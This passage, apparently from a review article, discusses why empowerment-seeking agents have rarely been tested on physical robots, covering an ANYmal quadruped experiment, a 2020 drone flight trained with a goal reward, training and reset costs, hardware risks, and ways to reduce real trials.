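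In simulation, this produced a wide range of speeds. When two of the other skill-learning methods were given all the robot's readings, the robot mainly changed its joint positions and hardly travelled. Some versions of Ji and colleagues' ant had the same problem of making small, easily recognised movements.

The physical test used ANYmal, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. Training included extra rewards for smooth movement, low energy use and a level body, partly to avoid damaging the hardware. In a separate comparison, the robot could learn varied skills without these rewards. To send ANYmal to a target, the skill code was calculated from the difference between the representations of the target and the current state, and updated as the robot moved. The robot walked accurately to two targets in succession and stopped at each, with no additional training. The skills can therefore work on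 hardware, but two targets are too few to judge how reliable they are.

*Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) also reports transferring learned skills from simulation to a physical quadruped. It lists relying less on expert knowledge as future work.

*Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) studied how people perceived a robot driven by another intrinsic reward, predictive information, which measures how much a robot's past sensor readings reveal about its future ones. Unlike empowerment, which depends on what the robot could do, predictive information depends on what it actually does, so this is not a test of empowerment either.

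### The drone flights had a goal

In 2020 a real drone flew with a policy from a research group that had worked on empowerment. Becker-Ehmck, Karl and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Fly via Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the policy inside a learned model of the drone's dynamics. Three of the four researchers had worked on the 2017 empowerment paper, which also trained policies in learned models. But the drone's task was to fly to a marker, and its reward was

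r = −(distance to marker)² − 0.1 (heading error)² − 0.1 (speed)² − 0.001 (control input)²

with distance in metres. A drone hovering 1 metre from the marker with the correct heading and no control input receives −1, and at 10 centimetres it receives −0.01. Nothing in the formula measures the drone's influence over its surroundings.

The drone was home-built and flew in a cage 3 metres long and 3 metres wide. The researchers collected less than 30 minutes of flight data, or about 25,000 steps. They then tested policies with different sensors from nine combinations of start and goal. In the simpler version of the task, the drone kept a fixed heading and had to stay within 30 centimetres of the marker for three seconds:

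| What the drone sensed | Success rate | Average time | Average final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity from external cameras | 100% | 2.5 s | 6.2 cm |
| Position from external cameras | 100% | 7.6 s | 6.5 cm |
| Onboard distance and motion sensors, with estimated velocity | 44% | 17.2 s | 7.3 cm |

Even the version with onboard sensors got its compass heading and the marker's position from the cameras. Without the velocity estimate, it could not complete the task. Good sensing would matter at least as much to a drone that sought empowerment.

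For about the first ten minutes of data, a conventional controller flew the drone towards random targets. Random commands, which many simulated agents start with, would have left the drone on the floor or stuck against a wall, much like the randomly controlled ball in the 2017 paper. Tilting too far in one direction could also quickly make the drone uncontrollable.

The earlier paper by Karl and colleagues contains only simulated experiments and lists deployment on physical systems as future work. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019), which presents another learned estimator of empowerment, also leaves physical environments to future work. Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg, a German university, ran a five-month project in 2020 on controlling drones by maximising information, but its project page, *Information Maximisation Drone Control*, gives no results. There appears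 to be no published flight of a real drone that followed a learned estimate of empowerment.

### What makes real robots difficult

The most obvious obstacle is the amount of training. Ji and colleagues trained SEE for 500 million steps on each ant test. At 20 steps a second, a physical robot would need to move continuously for about 290 days to match this. At the same rate, the whole D'Kitty experiment would take about four hours.

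A robot must also return to a suitable starting position between episodes. SEE's ant episodes lasted 400 steps, so 500 million steps make 1.25 million episodes. If each reset took only ten seconds, the resets would add another 145 days. A hundred robots could divide the time, but they would need space, supervision and repairs.

In Crafter, SEE also copies the state where its seeking policy stops and starts new skills from the copy. A physical robot cannot do this because it cannot exactly restore a posture, including the speed of every joint. The looser version of SEE, used for the ant and the gripper, does not need to restore states because it continues from the state it has reached.

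Trying many different actions can also damage the machine. Measuring how much influence a state offers may require trying an action that makes the robot fall, because a fall is a distinguishable outcome. Limiting the motors makes this safer, as it did for D'Kitty, but it also changes what the robot can do, which may change which states have high empowerment. A stronger motor reversed the preference of Salge and colleagues' simulated pendulum, so weaker motors on a real robot might alter the learned behaviour as well as slow it down.

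### Ways to reduce the real trials

A learned model, as in Karl and colleagues' method, lets the robot predict the results of risky actions without performing them. The drone's model became good enough for control with only 30 minutes of data, and Becker-Ehmck reports similar success in his 2022 thesis with a seven-joint robot arm after less than an hour of real interaction.

Estimating empowerment may require a better model than flying to a marker does. A policy with a goal needs accurate predictions mainly for the actions it is likely to take, while an empowerment estimate needs them for a wide range of actions in every state it scores, including some that a careful operator would never try when recording data. Prediction errors also accumulate over time. Becker-Ehmck and colleagues typically used imagined trajectories of only 3 to 10 steps, or 0.2 to 0.7 seconds, and trained a separate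 network to estimate the rewards beyond them. Karl and colleagues' one-step empowerment might suit such a model, but estimating influence over 100 steps, the average in SEE, would be much harder.

Training in simulation and transferring the result to a robot avoids most of the real trials, as it did for ANYmal, but it requires an accurate simulator. Simulator errors may be particularly harmful to an agent that seeks empowerment, because the agent could learn to prefer states where it has influence only in the simulator. Noise in real sensors may help by removing some trivial ways to score well.

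Running a trained policy takes much less computation than training it, because the robot no longer has to estimate empowerment. The drone ran both its policy and the network that estimated its state on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, inexpensive computer. Running both took longer than the 9 milliseconds between commands, so the policy chose eight commands at a time, once every 72 milliseconds.

Given these results, a feasible first experiment would be to replace the drone's goal reward with Karl and colleagues' empowerment estimate and train a new policy in the same kind of learned model. The experiment would test whether the drone moved away from the walls and stayed away, compared with a drone that had only the built-in flight controller and one with a simple rule for avoiding walls. Steady hovering would not be good evidence that the method worked, because the flight controller already keeps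 the drone level when it receives no commands.
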